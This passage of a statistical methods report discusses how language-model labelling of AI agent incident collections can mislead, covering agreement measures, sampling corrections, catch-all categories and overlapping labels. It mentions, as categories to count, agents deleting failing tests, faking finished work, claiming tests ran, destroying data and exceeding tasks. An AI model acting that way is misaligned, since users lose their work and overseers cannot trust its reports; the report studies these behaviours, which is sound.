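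The test is less informative about the number of incidents. The hand-picked posts covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise kappa. Weighted kappa also penalizes one-point disagreements least, yet the difference between a 4 and a 5 determines whether a post counts as an incident. A model could score 0.77 and still misclassify many posts as incidents or non-incidents.

### Agreement, consistency and truth

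High agreement or consistency can easily be mistaken for accuracy. The table separates four properties of a label.

| Property | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Compare the model's labels with human labels | Mistakes that people make too |
| Self-consistency | Run the same model again on the same reports | Mistakes that the model repeats |
| Agreement between models | Compare several models' labels | Mistakes that the models share |
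| Truth about the event | Compare the label with logs or files | Events that left no record |

A model can be self-consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it labelled every report "overeagerness". In the CLTR check, all nine models were highly self-consistent, but one reached only "fair" agreement with the experts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, give a similar example from political advertisements. Three runs of Gemma 4 had nearly identical but mediocre F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

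Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared five combinations of model and prompt on 2,889 tweets by American legislators that people had labelled civil or uncivil. For each pair of combinations, they looked at the tweets that at least one had mislabelled. On average, both had mislabelled 52% of these tweets, whereas about 13% would be expected if their errors were independent.

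All five gave the same wrong label to 298 tweets. Based on the published totals, between 10% and 16% of their unanimous labels were wrong. RoBERTa, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on hand-labelled examples, labelled 182 of the 298 correctly. Adding a different kind of model may therefore reveal more errors than adding another chatbot. The observatory found no benefit from averaging Opus 4.6 with any of the other models it tested.

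Even a label that every person and model agrees on may be wrong about the event. Suppose a user writes that an agent deleted failing tests to make its code pass. "Test tampering" is the right label for that complaint, but if a colleague's clean-up script actually deleted the tests, the label is wrong about the event, and nobody could tell by re-reading the post. If 95% of labels correctly describe the complaint and 80% of complaints correctly describe the event, about 76% of labels are right about what happened, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

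Studies of labelling usually leave this problem aside. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) define the true label of a subjective text as the one their expert review procedure would assign. They point out that treating this label as a fact about the world also requires assuming that the procedure measures what it is meant to.

### Errors that create false differences

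Labelling errors distort comparisons most when they affect one group more than another. Suppose that agents A and B each have 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe destructive actions. A's users usually paste the command log, so the model finds 90 of the 100. B's users describe the damage in their own words, and the model finds only 60. It also wrongly labels 18 other reports about each agent as destructive. This gives A 108 reports of destructive actions and B 78, so A appears 38% more destructive, even though about 96% of all the labels are correct.

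Errors that affect both agents equally usually make a real difference between them look smaller. If destructive actions made up 10% of one agent's reports and 20% of another's, a model that correctly labelled 80% of those reports and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as destructive would give shares of 12.5% and 20%. The second agent's share would appear to be 1.6 times the first's instead of twice.

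In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated both kinds of error for a study of drug safety. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic multiplied the odds of an allergic reaction by about 2.7 (an increase of 1.0 on the log-odds scale). Three simulated labellers then marked which records mentioned a reaction.

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
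|---|---|---|
| Random errors in 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers gave the worse estimates. One made the new drug look much safer than it was, and the other made it look more dangerous. The researcher could not have foreseen these errors from overall accuracy, which was almost the same for both.

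Labelling errors can also change over time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change the models they host without telling users. Results can differ even between versions in the same model family. In the MIT pilot, Sonnet 4.6 scored below zero on the EU AI Act risk level, while the older Sonnet 4 did not.

Relabelling the whole collection with one model and prompt, as MIT plans to do, removes the effect of model upgrades but not of changes in how people write. If users begin attaching logs to their posts, the same model may find more destructive actions in newer posts than in older ones.

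Writing style can affect severity ratings too. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassification, so his tool rates severity only from a structured summary of the harms. Reward Hacking in the Wild draws on both short bug reports and LessWrong discussions, which might describe the same folder deletion very differently. Its compilers could have a model rewrite a sample of posts in a neutral style and check whether the ratings change.

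### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

The largest study of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of the model, prompt or settings used for labelling. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

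They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusion changed. The table compares one of their best models with one of their worst.

| Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
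|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| **Overall risk of a wrong conclusion** | **31%** | **50%** |

(The overall risk is the average of the first row and the sum of the next two, so it gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference.)

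These figures depend partly on the researchers' decision to count a difference as real if its p-value was below 0.05. With that cutoff, a few changed labels could reverse a borderline result. The risk of a false positive approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was close to 0.05. The changes would look smaller to someone who compared the sizes of the differences. The models tested are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

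Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions. The observatory's agreement of 0.70 between experts therefore does not guarantee that a model's labels will give the right trend or the right comparison between products.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually have got it by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. Such choices could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real one, and reversed 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible in 70% of cases. Compilers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before they see the results, and by publishing the results from every combination they try.

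Including examples or adding detail to the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, much less than one might expect from the MIT pilot. The two findings may be compatible, because MIT's revision clarified the definitions of legal categories that the models had confused, and rewording an already clear instruction would probably have less effect.

Yang and Wang found similar problems when they replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme that improved pupils' writing, with an original effect size of 0.44. Essay scores from all eight language models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, with the highest 84% larger than the lowest. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original.

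The second study examined whether Russian state television linked officials more often with good economic news than with bad. The original human labels showed that it did, with a difference of 0.24 in predicted probability. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

More recent models still have this problem. In the study of legislators' tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used the labels to compare incivility between the two parties. Hand labels gave a lower rate for Republicans, after adjusting for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of language model and prompt, including those with GPT-5.5, gave a higher rate, and eight of those results were statistically significant. But on a task about political threats in articles, GPT-5.5 with worked examples in its prompt came very close to the result from hand labels. A researcher with only the models' labels could not have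 known on which task they were reliable.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

Hand-labelling a random sample makes it possible to correct a model's total without relabelling the whole collection. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the method has four steps:

1. Label every report with a fixed model and prompt.
2. Choose a random sample of reports and have people label them.
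3. Calculate how far the model's labels differ from the human labels on average in the sample.
4. Subtract that difference from the model's share among the remaining reports.

As a formula, the estimated share is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(x) − (1/n) Σ [f(x) − y]

The first sum covers the N reports that only the model has labelled, and the second covers the n reports in the hand-labelled sample. For each report, f(x) is 1 if the model applies the label and 0 if not, and y codes the human label in the same way. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

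Suppose that the compilers of Reward Hacking in the Wild hand-label a random 200 of their 3,607 reports for overeagerness, with these results:

| | Human: overeager | Human: not overeager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: overeager | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| Model: not overeager | 8 | 104 | 112 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

The model applied the label to 88 reports and people applied it to 72, so the model's share was 8 percentage points too high. Among the other 3,407 reports, the model's share is 43.4%. Subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected share of 35.4%, or about 1,280 reports in the whole collection instead of 1,566.

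The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √(s²_d/n + s²_f/N)

where s²_d is the variance of the differences between the model's labels and the human labels, and s²_f is the variance of the model's labels. Here they are 0.154 and 0.246, which gives a margin of 5.7 percentage points. The 200 hand labels alone would have given 36%, with a margin of 6.7 points.

The gain is modest because the model was wrong on 32 of the 200 reports. If it had been wrong on eight, four in each direction, the margin would have been 3.2 points. Matching that margin with hand labels alone would have taken about 900 reports. If the model had been wrong on 60, the correction would have given a wider interval than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight of the model's labels, down to zero if they are useless.

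*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of a collection, which would be 180–360 of these reports. The right number depends on how accurate the model is and how small a difference the compilers want to detect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating it.

### Rare labels and comparisons

A simple random sample is not much use for rare labels. Only 15 of the 3,607 reports carry the label "hidden backdoors", so a random 200 would include about one of them. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which allows compilers to sample some reports more heavily than others, as long as they know each report's chance of selection and that chance is never zero.

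The method replaces each report's label with a corrected value:

ỹ = g + (R/π) · (y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, R is 1 if a person has labelled the report and 0 if not, and π is the report's chance of being selected for hand-labelling. A report without a hand label keeps its predicted label. In a hand-labelled report, any prediction error counts 1/π times, because it represents similar errors in reports that nobody checked.

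Suppose the compilers read all 15 reports labelled "hidden backdoors" and a random 5% of the rest, about 180 reports. They find that 9 of the 15 labels are correct and that the model missed one backdoor among the 180. If the model's labels are used as the predictions, the corrected total is 9 + 1/0.05 = 29. The estimate is very uncertain because one missed report adds 20 to the total, but readers can't see that uncertainty from the published count of 15.

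The corrected values can also replace the model's labels in comparisons between products or months. This addresses errors that affect one group more than another, if the sample includes enough reports from each group. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction made the intervals reliable.

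In the tweet study, the correction brought the comparison between the parties close to the result from hand labels, even for the model with the worst errors. But it made the results much less precise. With 10% of the tweets hand-labelled, the best model's interval was 20% wider than the interval from the hand labels alone, and the worst model's was 84% wider. Combining three models made the interval about as narrow as the one from the hand labels alone, so the models' labels still added no precision.

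Baumann and colleagues also found it hard to improve on human labels alone. With 100 human labels and no model, they found a false difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where no real one existed, compared with 30–38% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections also reduced false differences, but caused researchers to miss many more real ones than the uncorrected mixture did. For a collection of a few thousand reports, compilers would probably gain more from a few hundred extra hand labels than from a better model.

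### Limits of the correction

The accuracy of the corrected total depends on the human labels used to correct it. If two experts' agreement on severity is only 0.31, a different pair could produce a different correction. Chew and Williams propose having ordinary reviewers label the sample and an expert decide the labels for a random part of it. That part can include more of the cases where the reviewers disagreed, but it must also include some where they agreed, since both could be wrong. In their experiments, when the reviewers' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

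Compilers also need a fresh sample after they finish adjusting the prompt. If MIT used its ten incidents to correct the tracker's totals, the correction would be too small, because the new prompt was designed to fix the errors on those incidents. Song, Kluger and colleagues call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), and use house price data to show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

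The method also cannot correct for selection that happened before labelling. A sample of the 3,607 published reports supports conclusions about those reports only. If the compilers had left out another 2,000 reports, 60% of which described overeagerness, the share across all 5,607 would be about 44%. The correction from 43.4% to 35.4% would be right for the published reports, but it would move the figure further from the share in the larger group.

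The compilers could extend the sample to reports they collected but didn't publish, including the posts from X, but not to failures that nobody posted. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, every method they tested gives biased results, including an analysis that uses only the true values. AI agent failures fit this description because users are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unwanted edit.

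## Catch-all categories

Hand-labelling a sample can correct a category's total only if the labellers know what belongs in the category. Neither the home page nor the compilers' essay defines "other misalignment", the second most common label in Reward Hacking in the Wild. It covers 1,555 of the 3,607 reports (43.1%), 11 fewer than overeagerness. The compilers have published their classification code, which presumably contains the wording given to the model.

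The guide *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* describes the label as behaviour that departs from the user's intent in ways the other categories don't cover. Its examples include an agent that picks an incompatible library and one that rewrites working code in a different style. These may be the guide's own illustrations. The rewrite could equally count as overeagerness, since nobody asked for it.

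### What the label can hold

A report could end up under "other misalignment" for at least five reasons. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of report | Example | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| A real type of failure that has no label yet | An agent claims it ran the tests, but it never did | The compilers create a category |
| Too vague to classify | "It went crazy on my project again" | The compilers ask for details or set it aside |
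| An ordinary software bug | The program crashes and loses the chat history | The compilers remove it |
| A case the classifier was unsure of | An agent skips a slow test, perhaps to save time and perhaps to hide a failure | A person decides |
| A report that also has a specific label | An agent deletes a folder and then gives a confusing explanation | The specific label may be enough |

Much of the catch-all category could consist of failure types that have no label of their own. The published table has no label for work that only looks finished, which is one of the two main problems described in the compilers' essay. The compilers also call the whole collection "reward hacking" and count overeagerness as a form of it, so their definition is much broader than the classifier's.

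The catch-all categories probably also contain ordinary bugs, because many of the reports come from GitHub issues. The confidence threshold of 0.9 should have removed the doubtful cases if the score measures confidence in the category. But the score may instead measure confidence that an agent misbehaved, which can be high even when the right category is unclear.

Readers can infer little from the published totals about how often "other misalignment" appears alongside a specific label. If every report has at least one of the 13 labels, from 260 to all 1,555 of the "other misalignment" reports could have no other label.

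### How much the catch-all could hide

If a tenth of the 1,555 reports were really reward hacking, and none of them already had that label, the reward hacking count would grow by 72%, from 217 to about 372, and overtake both unauthorized access and sycophancy. The table shows the same calculation for other labels.

| Label | Published count | If 1% of the catch-all belongs here | If 10% does |
|---|---|---|---|
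| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 1,582 (+1%) | 1,721 (+10%) |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 638 (+3%) | 777 (+25%) |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 233 (+7%) | 372 (+72%) |
| Test tampering | 45 | 61 (+35%) | 200 (+346%) |
| Hidden backdoors | 15 | 31 (+104%) | 170 (+1,037%) |

The count for overeagerness is fairly reliable, but misplaced reports can easily distort the counts for rare labels. Sixteen reports wrongly labeled as hidden backdoors would double that label's count.

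### How language models use an "other" option

Language models often fail to choose "none of the above" when they should. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answers from multiple-choice maths questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid. The models still picked a wrong answer between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%.

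The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On questions it had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong answer 9% of the time when the instructions mentioned that there might be no valid option, and 31% of the time when they mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that kept recalculating to try to match one of the listed numbers instead of choosing "something else". Gemma mishandled that option in about 29% of its outputs, and Llama in about 14%.

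Labelling incident reports is similar to coding survey answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested how well three models from 2024 could sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories. Their F1 scores were around 0.9 for clear reasons such as incentives and fun, but between 0.02 and 0.3 for the catch-all categories. The models also used "other" much less than human coders had. This may be partly because the prompt told them to make their best guess in hard cases. GPT-4o's average F1 rose from 0.71 with worked examples in the prompt to 0.87 after training on about 4,000 human-coded answers, and most of the gain came from the catch-all categories.

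Models can also overuse a catch-all. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on a codebook (a set of written labelling rules) for political statements about European summits. Of 70 statements that the model put in the fallback category, "descriptive", 29 belonged elsewhere. The rules for statements about the future contradicted each other, and the model often resolved the conflict by choosing the fallback.

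The 43.1% figure could therefore be too high or too low. If the classifier avoided "other" as the survey models did, more than 1,555 reports would fit no named category. But those models had to choose one label per answer. A classifier that can give several labels can add "other misalignment" to a report without removing another label, so it may do so too often.

### When a clearer definition looks like a trend

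Rewording one category can change the counts of others. Tai and Li tested a second codebook, which sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, including "other". Of the reports that belonged in "other", Llama labelled only 42% correctly and labelled 30% as assassinations. The codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else. It also allowed coders to label any body with bullet wounds an assassination, even without evidence that the killer had targeted that person.

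Tai and Li rewrote both entries. In the sample they had used to find the problem, the number of riots that the model labelled "other" fell from 13 to 6, although they had not changed the definition of a riot. F1 also rose for "other" and riots in a fresh sample. If they had made this change halfway through a monthly series, the graph would have shown an increase in riots.

Suppose a collection of agent failures receives 200 reports a month, of which 20 describe reward hacking. Through June, the classifier labels 12 of these correctly and puts the other 8 under "other misalignment", which totals 86 reports a month. In July, a clearer prompt raises the number labeled correctly to 18. Reported reward hacking rises by 50%, while the catch-all category falls from 86 reports to 80, a 7% drop that could easily be mistaken for random variation.

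A new model can cause the same kind of shift, and a prompt tuned for the old model may not suit the new one. When Tai and Li revised a definition to help Gemma 4 31B, Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.044 but Llama's fell by 0.029.

### Garbage codes in cause-of-death statistics

Health statisticians have dealt with oversized catch-all categories for decades. According to *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*, Murray and Lopez introduced the term "garbage coding" in 1996 for assigning deaths to causes that are not useful for public health. Sepsis is a typical garbage code because it can result from malaria, diabetes or a road accident, and the death certificate should name that original cause.

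The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause worldwide, counts the deaths recorded under garbage codes and reassigns them to likelier causes. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes the study's four classes of garbage code.

| Class | Example | Possible true causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sepsis | Almost any disease or injury |
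| 2 | Unspecified unintentional injury | Any injury |
| 3 | Cancer at an ill-defined site | Any cancer |
| 4 | Unspecified stroke | One of three kinds of stroke |

Classes 1 and 2 made up 16.9% of registered deaths, and all four classes together made up about 29%. In 2015, the share in classes 1 and 2 ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% depending on the place.

The study uses proportional redistribution for about 40% of garbage-coded deaths, dividing them among the plausible causes in the same proportions as the properly coded deaths, separately for each age group, sex, place and year. For another 32%, it uses certificates that list several causes to work out which diseases usually lead to a condition such as sepsis. Redistribution and some related corrections moved ischaemic stroke from 28th to 5th among causes of death in the United States.

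Proportional redistribution assumes that every plausible cause is equally likely to end up under the garbage code, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It would probably be wrong for agent failures. Users can describe a deleted database more easily than a faked result, so faked results probably make up a larger share of the catch-all than of the named categories. The method would also do little for Reward Hacking in the Wild as a whole, because it would enlarge every named category by the same percentage and leave their ranking unchanged.

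The more elaborate methods rest on assumptions too. The method based on multiple causes uses the study's own earlier estimates, so an overestimate for one disease can carry over into the next round. Methods can also produce very different results. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* reports that an earlier method assigned all heart-failure deaths among men over 50 in developed countries to ischaemic heart disease, while the comparable figure under its own method was 25%.

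Small categories are especially vulnerable. *Mortality from Alcoholic Cardiomyopathy* (Manthey and Rehm, 2019) compares two estimates of deaths from a heart disease caused by heavy drinking. An estimate based on death registers gave about 26,000 deaths worldwide in 2015, while the Global Burden of Disease study gave more than 90,000. In the registers, the death rate peaked at ages 60–64 and then fell, much as drinking does. In the Global Burden of Disease estimates, it kept rising and was highest among people aged 85 and over, which Manthey and Rehm consider implausible.

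*Redistributing deaths by ill-defined and unspecified causes on cancer mortality in Brazil* took a more direct approach, basing its redistribution shares on an investigation of misclassified deaths. Compilers of agent-failure datasets could do the same with little work. If they read a random sample of 200 of the 1,555 "other misalignment" reports and found that 20 described reward hacking, the estimated total for reward hacking would be 372, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 310 to 435.

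A better form can prevent some garbage codes. Norway began introducing electronic death certificates in 2018, and the new form prompts doctors for a more specific diagnosis if they enter only an ill-defined one. Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, found garbage codes on 25.6% of paper certificates and 20.1% of electronic ones. They warn that a fall in garbage codes can create false rises or falls in the named causes. A new classifier prompt would cause the same problem.

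### Rules for a residual category

Compilers could start by replacing "other misalignment" with three codes: "not misbehaviour", "insufficient information" and "new type". They would then remove reports coded "not misbehaviour" from the total and look for missing categories among those coded "new type". Survey researchers already make similar distinctions. A German coding scheme reproduced in *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) has separate codes for "others", "not specified", "don't know" and a language model's refusal to answer.

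Each code needs its own conditions, because defining a code by exclusion contributed to the problems in the Pakistani codebook. "Insufficient information" might apply only when a report doesn't describe what the agent did. If the classifier can add "new type" to a report that already has a specific label, the compilers should also publish how many reports have no specific label.

People should then read a random sample from each code, which is more useful than a sample from the whole collection. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one author read 30 random incidents from a catalogue of 199 and agreed with every root cause given. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 10%, and a small category might contribute only one or two incidents to a sample that size.

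Running several models on the catch-all category could help readers find the hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. Models may also help find new types of failure. OpenAI reports using them to search conversations for misbehaviour that it doesn't already test for.

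The compilers should publish the catch-all count beside the count for every named category, so that a reader who sees 217 reports of reward hacking also sees that 1,555 reports carry the catch-all label. When they add a category or change a definition, they should relabel the whole collection and publish a table showing how many reports moved from each label to each other label. Readers could then tell how much of a rise in a category's count came from the new definitions.

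### Why keep a catch-all

Without a catch-all category, the table might look more informative, but the classifier would have to guess, and readers could not tell the guesses from the other labels. A wrong specific label can be worse than a vague one. The 2003 complaint about GM's ignition switch had two codes, "Unknown or Other" and a headlight code that pointed investigators to the wrong part.

Paeth and colleagues argue that incident databases should make room for uncertainty. A smaller share of cases in catch-all categories does not necessarily mean better data. Norway's electronic death certificates are more specific, but a doctor may guess when the form prompts for a diagnosis, and that would also lower the share of garbage codes.

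Compilers can also report a range instead of a single count. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes bounds that don't require one correct label for every text. If the existing reward hacking labels are all correct and any missing cases are in the catch-all, the true number of reward hacking reports is between 217 and 1,772, or 6% to 49% of the collection. If reading 200 of the catch-all reports by hand gave the result supposed above, that range would narrow to about 9–12%.

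## Multiple labels, duplicate reports and entries that cover many events

Adding up the category counts in Reward Hacking in the Wild could count the same report more than once, even if every label were correct, because a report can have several labels. Duplicate posts and entries that cover many events also make the number of reports an unreliable measure of the number of incidents.

### How much the labels overlap

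The thirteen published counts add up to 4,902 labels on 3,607 reports, an average of 1.36 per report, so the percentages add up to 136%. If every report has at least one label, 1,295 of the labels are second or later labels on a report, so at most 1,295 reports (36%) have more than one.

The true number of reports with several labels is lower if some have three or more. If they had 2.5 labels on average, there would be about 860 of them (1,295/1.5), or 24%. The smallest number consistent with the published counts is 184, but those reports would need about eight labels each, which is implausible.

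The table lists only thirteen of the compilers' fourteen categories, so the upper limit of 1,295 may be too low. The missing category may have no published reports. But if 300 reports carried only that label, the 4,902 listed labels would belong to the other 3,307 reports, and up to 1,595 of those could have more than one label.

The totals give even less information about how often two particular labels occur together. Anywhere from none to all of the 622 reports of destructive actions could also carry the label "overeagerness", so a reader can't tell whether agents usually destroy data by doing more than they were asked.

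### Real overlap and inflated overlap

Some overlap between labels is informative because each label describes a different aspect of the failure. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent fixes it but also tidies up the project and deletes a folder of data. "Overeagerness" describes how the agent exceeded its task, and "destructive actions" describes the result.

Labels also overlap when one definition falls within another. Editing a test so that faulty code passes is both test tampering and reward hacking. If the edit raises a published score, the classifier might add "metric spoofing" too, and one act would add three labels to the total. The three labels appear 349 times, possibly in as few as 217 reports.

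The prompt also affects the number of labels. A model asked for the best label will give only one. If asked for every label that applies, it may add a second whenever it is unsure, but it could also give too few. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) finds that models generate labels one at a time, with probabilities that don't match how often human annotators chose each label.

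Models can overuse some labels and underuse others. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compared how often the language model LLaDA applied each of 20 topics to news stories with how often the topics were correct. The basic version was off by an average of about 10 percentage points, overusing the label for company earnings and underusing most of the rare ones. A version trained to follow instructions was off by about 5.5 points. A classifier of agent failures with the same tendency would make overeagerness look too common and hidden backdoors too rare.

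Small errors also accumulate across categories. If a classifier decides separately whether each of fourteen categories applies to a report, and only one does, it has thirteen chances to add a wrong label. At a 2% error rate for each, it adds an average of 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 wrong labels per report. If the errors are independent, about 23% of reports get at least one.

In the published counts, each of the four rarest labels appears on fewer than 2% of reports, so none of them can have a false positive rate of 2%. If the other nine labels had that rate, they could still account for nearly 600 false ones, almost half of the 1,295 extra labels.

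### Which statements the counts support

Overlap doesn't affect statements about a single label, but it does affect most statements that combine labels.

| Statement about the published reports | Do the counts support it? |
|---|---|
| 17.2% carry the label "destructive actions" | Yes |
| More carry "overeagerness" than "sycophancy" | Yes |
| 61% carry "overeagerness" or "destructive actions" | No, the share could be anywhere from 43% to 61% |
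| They describe 4,902 separate failures | No, one failure can have several labels |
| At least 83% carry one of the five most common labels | Yes, if every report has a listed label |

*3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* similarly says that the top five categories cover the overwhelming majority of reports. This is correct because the other eight labels appear only 594 times, so at most 594 reports can lack a top-five label.

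The guide also wrongly presents the counts as a pie chart, whose slices should be parts of a whole that don't overlap. The total in the chart's title is 3,607, but the slices add up to 4,852. Overeagerness therefore takes up 32% of the circle, although 43.4% of reports carry the label. A bar chart with one bar per label would have avoided this problem. Separately, the last slice is labeled 327 for "6 categories", but seven categories remain and their counts add up to 377.

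### Counting each report once

If compilers want the label totals to add up to the number of reports, they can use fractional counting, which counts a report with two labels as half a report under each label. They can also use a written rule to choose one primary label for each report. The table compares these methods for 100 invented reports. Of these, 50 describe only overeagerness, 10 describe only destruction, 30 describe both and 10 describe something else.

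| Method | Overeager | Destructive | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label | 80 | 40 | 10 | 130 |
| Fractional counting | 65 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| Primary label, with damage taking priority | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Primary label, with overstepping taking priority | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Fractional counts are suitable for a pie chart, but a category's fractional count changes when its reports gain or lose other labels. If the classifier began adding "other misalignment" to 25 of the 50 reports that describe only overeagerness, the fractional count for overeagerness would fall from 65 to 52.5, while the ordinary count would stay at 80.

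When each incident gets only one primary label, the totals depend on the rule for choosing among labels that fit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combined records from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor to test whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind AI incidents. It gave each incident one of 24 risk types but allowed several types of harm. Under its rules, an incident in which an agent deletes files normally counts as a lack of capability or robustness, not as an AI pursuing its own goals. Another team could reasonably choose the opposite rule and count many more cases of AI pursuing its own goals in the same records.

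Detailed rules seem to make a primary label easier to apply consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder agreed with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents, measured across all the labels that Allmendinger and colleagues used.

A co-occurrence table keeps the information that both methods discard, because it shows how many reports have each pair of labels. Thirteen labels make 78 pairs. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, already includes the overlap between its two scores.

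Such a table would also help detect nested definitions. If "reward hacking" (217 reports) and "test tampering" (45) were unrelated, about 3 reports would carry both. If 40 did, the classifier would be treating test tampering as a kind of reward hacking. If none did, it would probably be treating them as alternatives. A table of pairs can't distinguish one report with three labels from three reports with two labels each, so the compilers should also publish the number of reports with each exact combination of labels.

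### Measuring agreement on sets of labels

Ordinary kappa can compare two labellers on one label at a time. Comparing whole sets requires a way to give partial credit, and there are three common measures:

- Hamming agreement is the share of categories on which the labellers made the same decision, including decisions not to apply a label.
- The Jaccard index is the number of labels they both used divided by the number that at least one of them used.
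- MASI multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that penalises conflicting choices. The factor is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they only partly overlap and 0 if they have nothing in common.

*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives the formulas for two sets of labels, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

MASI(A, B) = J(A, B) · M(A, B)

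Suppose one labeller assigns a report two of the thirteen available categories, "overeagerness" and "destructive actions". The table shows how agreement with a second labeller would be scored.

| Second labeller's choice | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness, destructive actions | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Overeagerness | 92% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Overeagerness, other misalignment | 85% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
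| Sycophancy | 77% | 0 | 0 |

Hamming agreement is 77% even when the labellers choose nothing in common, because both leave most categories unmarked. Correcting for chance removes most of this effect. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which three people labelled four sentences from news articles, choosing from 31 types of bias. Their Hamming agreement was 91.4%, but chance alone would produce 88.8%, so the corrected agreement was only (0.914 − 0.888)/(1 − 0.888), or about 0.23.

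Nobody used 20 of the 31 types. Removing them lowers the uncorrected agreement to 75.8% but leaves the corrected figure at 0.23. A compiler could therefore raise the uncorrected agreement just by adding categories that rarely apply.

The agreement score also depends on the method used to correct for chance. Menzner and Leidner tried two other methods on the same sentences, with different assumptions about chance, and got 0.90 and 0.83. They recommend choosing the method in advance and reporting agreement for each label. In their example, agreement ranged from perfect for "faulty analogy" to slightly worse than chance for "political bias", although four sentences are far too few to say much about either label.

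Jaccard and MASI scores also need to be corrected for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha does this for any measure of distance between sets. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa has the same form. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) uses a weighted kappa for social media posts that can count as hate speech, fear speech or both. Its weights are based on the Jaccard index and a second factor like MASI's.

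### Merging duplicate reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 qualifying posts to 698 incidents in three stages. They compared short summaries of the posts, scoring similarity from 0 to 1 based on the distinctive words that two summaries share.

| Stage | What they merged or changed | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45 | 809 |
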